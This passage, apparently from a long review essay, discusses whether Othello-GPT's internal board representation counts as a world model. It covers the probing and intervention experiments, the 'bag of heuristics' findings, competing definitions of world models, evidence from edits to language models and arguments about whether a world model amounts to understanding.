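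The result is less clear for the game with adjacent moves and no flips, because its legal moves do depend on colour. The inverse map's score of −0.03 also varied widely between training runs. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the map only to positions after move 20, the score rose to +0.86. This showed that the network could respond to a changed disc, and that the earlier attempts had failed because they wrote the change in a form it couldn't use.

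## Is a board that the network uses a world model, and does it show understanding?

Othello-GPT's board counts as a world model under most definitions, including fairly demanding ones. It is much weaker evidence that large language models understand the world, because that conclusion also requires that networks trained on text build similar models and that having such a model amounts to understanding.

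### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't compute the board as a programmer would, by starting from the opening position and updating it after each move. If it finishes the board for move 19 in layer 5, attention heads at move 20 can read that board only from layer 6 onwards, too late to help build the new board in layer 5. A game also takes up to 60 updates, and the network has only eight layers. So it has to build each board from unfinished information about the earlier ones.

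In 2024, students in a training programme led by Nanda looked for the method it uses instead. They found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover a small part of the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses one example in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). A neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. That is correct if the move outflanked B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, but it can be wrong if the move flipped discs in a different line. When the rule is wrong, the network usually still reaches the right answer, but in a later layer. The students' best guess was that the network works out the board by adding up many such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

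Several people replied that this may be close to the best a transformer of this shape can do. When an ordinary program finds legal moves, the processor carries out a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if they all ran at once. One person drew on the theory of circuits, where a family of circuits counts as an algorithm if a short program can generate all of them. By the same standard, thousands of local rules could amount to one algorithm if a short description generates them. It is an open question whether Othello-GPT's rules have such a description.

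The word "heuristic" also fits only part of what the students found. They studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, and found neurons that respond to particular lines of discs. An Othello board has 1,036 lines along which a move could outflank the opponent's discs. Neurons in three of the later layers, each tied to one or more lines that allow the same move, covered about three quarters of these lines almost perfectly. But "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine" is one case of the actual rule of Othello rather than a rule of thumb, and the 1,036 cases together are the whole rule.

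Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from up to four questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5 (counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing the neurons severely damaged them.

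They then switched off the neurons tied to one line and measured the probability of the move that the line made legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, this probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% when a different line made the move legal. The neurons do what their trees describe, but the move usually kept more than 1% of its original probability, so something else in the network must support it too.

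The rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which mostly turn the board into moves. The trees fit the earlier layers, which build the board, less well. Singh and colleagues also cite research that found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow local rules. So the evidence for a bag of heuristics is weakest for how the network builds the board, which is what the phrase was supposed to describe.

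Even if the students are right, a board built from local rules can still be a model, just as a street map drawn with shortcuts is still a map. The local rules matter if they make the board wrong in places or prevent it from being used for a new purpose.

### Which definitions the board meets

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "world model". In the weak sense, a network has a world model if a researcher can decode the state of the world from the network's activations. In the strong sense, the network must also use the model, and the model must be coherent rather than a set of local fragments and must support generalisation to new situations.

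Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a more exact definition. All three worked on the original Othello paper. They split a network into two parts: *f*₁ turns the input into activations, and *f*₂ turns the activations into the output. Let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) the input that results from it, and φ₁(*w*) a simplified description of it. The activations contain a world model if a simple function *g* can recover that description:

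$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

In Othello, *w* is a game in progress and α(*w*) is its list of moves. The description φ₁(*w*) gives the state of all 64 squares, and *g* is a linear probe. This is too easy to satisfy by itself, so they add further conditions. The condition that the network uses the model is

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

where *z* stands for the activations and *h* picks out the part of the output that matters, such as which moves the network treats as legal. The function φ₂ computes the same thing from the model alone. For Othello-GPT, φ₂ is just the rule for legal moves. The equation should also hold for edited activations, and the intervention experiments tested exactly that.

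| Condition | What it requires | Does Othello-GPT's board meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple probe can read the state from the activations | Yes |
| Learned | An equally simple probe cannot read it from the input | Yes for the discs' colours; no for empty squares, which follow directly from the move list |
| Emergent | A simple probe cannot read it from the output | Yes; Black's openings C5 and D6 allow the same replies but produce different boards |
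| Causal | The state determines some aspect of the output | Yes, to a good approximation |
| Causally complete | The state determines the whole output | Nearly, in the middle layers |
| Coherent and general | One consistent model that works in new situations | Largely, within standard Othello |

The board comes close to being causally complete partly because the task makes this easy. In random games every legal move is equally likely, and the mine/theirs encoding removes the need to know whose turn it is, so the board alone would determine an ideal network's output. The signs of shortcuts late in the game are evidence against full completeness, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the network combines its world model with brittle heuristics.

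Van Duijn and colleagues cite 2024 tests of coherence by Vafa and colleagues. A network trained on random Othello games passed them, but one trained on championship games failed. The textbook attributes this to coverage, because random play reaches all parts of the game while expert play covers only a small part. That is plausible, but the championship set that Li and colleagues used was also far smaller than their random one. If Vafa's networks learned from the same two sets, the amount of data could explain much of the difference.

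The network handles new situations, such as openings missing from its training data and boards that no game can reach. By Mitchell's definition, a world model should also be abstract and easy to use for answering questions. She compares Othello-GPT's board to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions through many special-purpose corrections, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She gives adapting to a 10×10 board as an example of what the network can't do. Othello-GPT could never pass that test, since it has no tokens for the extra squares, but the comparison with people is fair because someone who knows the rules could play on the larger board at once.

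Definitions differ on whether a world model must also represent change over time. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) defines a world model as something that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. There is less evidence that Othello-GPT models change. It represents which discs the latest move flipped, but it doesn't apply each move to a finished copy of the previous board. One way to test this would be to edit a disc at an early move and check whether the boards at later moves change to match.

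### Are world models just very rich statistics?

A reader commenting on Nanda's blog post argued that the distinction behind the debate, between statistical prediction and a world model, is artificial. On this view, Othello-GPT is still a statistical predictor, and its statistics are complicated enough to look like a world model. A large enough table of how often each move follows each sequence of earlier moves, built from unlimited data, would predict as well as any network. There is no obvious point between a small table and a large network at which a world model appears.

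Nanda answered that a world model is an actual algorithm and that it generalises differently from a table. The edits support the claim about generalisation. A table has no entry for a sequence it has never recorded, and Othello-GPT still found the legal moves on edited boards that no sequence can produce. The claim that a world model is an algorithm looks less secure after the students' study, at least if "algorithm" means something short and tidy. The reader was also right that there is no sharp boundary. A network could represent half the squares accurately, or use its board in half of all positions, and deciding whether to call that a world model would tell us little more about the network.

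One commenter expected the network's representation of the board to shrink if the network were trained to win instead of to predict legal moves, because training only for reward doesn't preserve information that has no effect on the reward. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first turn, the perfect player would press it and learn nothing else. Chess endgame tables are a real example, since they play perfectly but contain no recognisable chess concepts.

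Others objected that this describes the end point of unlimited training, which real networks don't reach. Many different networks can also play equally well, whether or not they represent the board internally.

The championship network also learned only to predict moves, and from far less data, so the commenter was wrong to take its poorer board as a sign that better players discard the board. The theoretical point stands, but it probably has limited force for ordinary Othello. A player who faces varied opponents still has to find legal moves, which requires knowing the colours of most of the discs that matter. Training to win might make a network neglect squares with no bearing on its next move, but there is less reason for it to drop the whole board.

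### From Othello to language models

In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng called Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and concluded that they understand the world "to some extent". He acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, which makes the question philosophical. His other reason was that models that learn to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages, which he found hard to explain without understanding.

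This argument depends first on the premise that networks trained on text build models like Othello-GPT's. Nanda warned that Othello-GPT and language models differ in many ways. Othello has far fewer possible states than the world people write about, and its exact rules always determine the right answer. Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than it needs and only one task, so it can represent the board even if that takes a lot of capacity. Language models could always use more capacity than they have.

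Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello games and found that their internal representations were very similar, matching them with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. This makes it unlikely that the board is peculiar to one network. The study provides little evidence about what models learn from text, because these models learned Othello from Othello games, and pretraining on language often did not help. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit the representations, so their evidence does not show that the models use the board.

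Text may be worse training data than random Othello games. Van Duijn and colleagues describe networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly but failed when the researchers introduced valid detours, and their predictions implied a street map full of impossible streets. Like taxi drivers, writers cover only the parts of the world that interest them. The textbook concludes that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense, and have them in the strong sense only where their training data are dense enough.

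Even the weak evidence needs careful interpretation. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2's activations. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough geographic map. A probe could be decoding information already in the text, in which case what it finds would not meet their "learned" condition.

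### Edits to language models

What would help Ng's argument most is an experiment in which someone edits a state of the world inside a general language model and the model works out the consequences. Researchers have done several things that come close:

- In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked the writer's mood in a network trained to predict Amazon reviews. Fixing it at one value produced positive text, and fixing it at another produced negative text.
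- Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to descriptions in many languages and to images. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, clamping it to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.
- Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates possible rhyme words before it writes the second line of a couplet. Suppressing the planned word, or inserting another, changed the line.
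- Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B stories in which a character holds a false belief. Probes could read the character's belief and the true state of affairs separately, and steering the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models did, including on tasks that the probes were not trained for.

All four experiments show that the model uses what the researchers found. But the rhyme experiment concerns a plan for the model's own text, and the bridge experiment mostly made the model keep bringing up the bridge. The false-belief experiment is closest to the Othello work because it concerns a situation described in a story.

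The Othello edits still passed a much stricter test than a change in scores on false-belief questions, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should be legal after each edit. Suppose that in a story, a boy leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. A comparable experiment would edit the chocolate's location inside the model, then check whether the model's answers about where the chocolate is, where the boy will look and what he will find all fit the new location.

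Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will at best have "local" world models, which work for some kinds of input but not others. Local models would be enough to support Ng's claim of understanding "to some extent", but researchers would have to show separately for each subject that a system has one. As of February 2025, Mitchell found no strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models.

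### Does a world model amount to understanding?

Gupta and Pruthi argue that having a world model doesn't show understanding, whether or not networks turn out to contain one. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either. Someone who understands the machine would say that the domino stays standing because 641 is prime.

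They make the same point about science and mathematics. Checking every step of a proof doesn't tell you why the proof takes that route. You can picture the electrons in Niels Bohr's atom jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Similarly, corners are valuable in Othello because a disc there can never flip, since no opposing disc can go beyond it. A network could track every disc correctly without representing this.

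An obvious reply is that a world model can include abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that the idea would then fit anything, since its defenders could always add another state. This seems too pessimistic about experiments on actual networks, which can test whether a probe finds a state for "prime" and whether editing that state changes the answer. Gupta and Pruthi's examples do show, however, that finding a model of the board, such as the discs and flips found in Othello-GPT, doesn't establish how much of the game the network represents.

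Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding means representing facts and tracking how they change. Principled understanding means having a compact rule that unifies many facts. Othello-GPT's board fits the state-of-the-world kind well. The case for principled understanding is weaker, because separate neurons handle separate lines where a person would apply one rule. Still, the neurons cover nearly every line, which is more than a memorised sample of games would cover.

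Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, and asks what else follows. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, and both could answer every question about the map correctly. If both then receive reports about which places are connected in a different area, one might draw a new map while the other can only go on using the old one. Questions about the original map, however many, would not have revealed this difference.

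By this reasoning, the edits show that Othello-GPT can apply a model of the board, and its training shows that the process can produce one. Neither shows that the finished network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Wu notes that Ng never claimed it could, and is willing to call the network's use of its board "understanding" if the word means only that.
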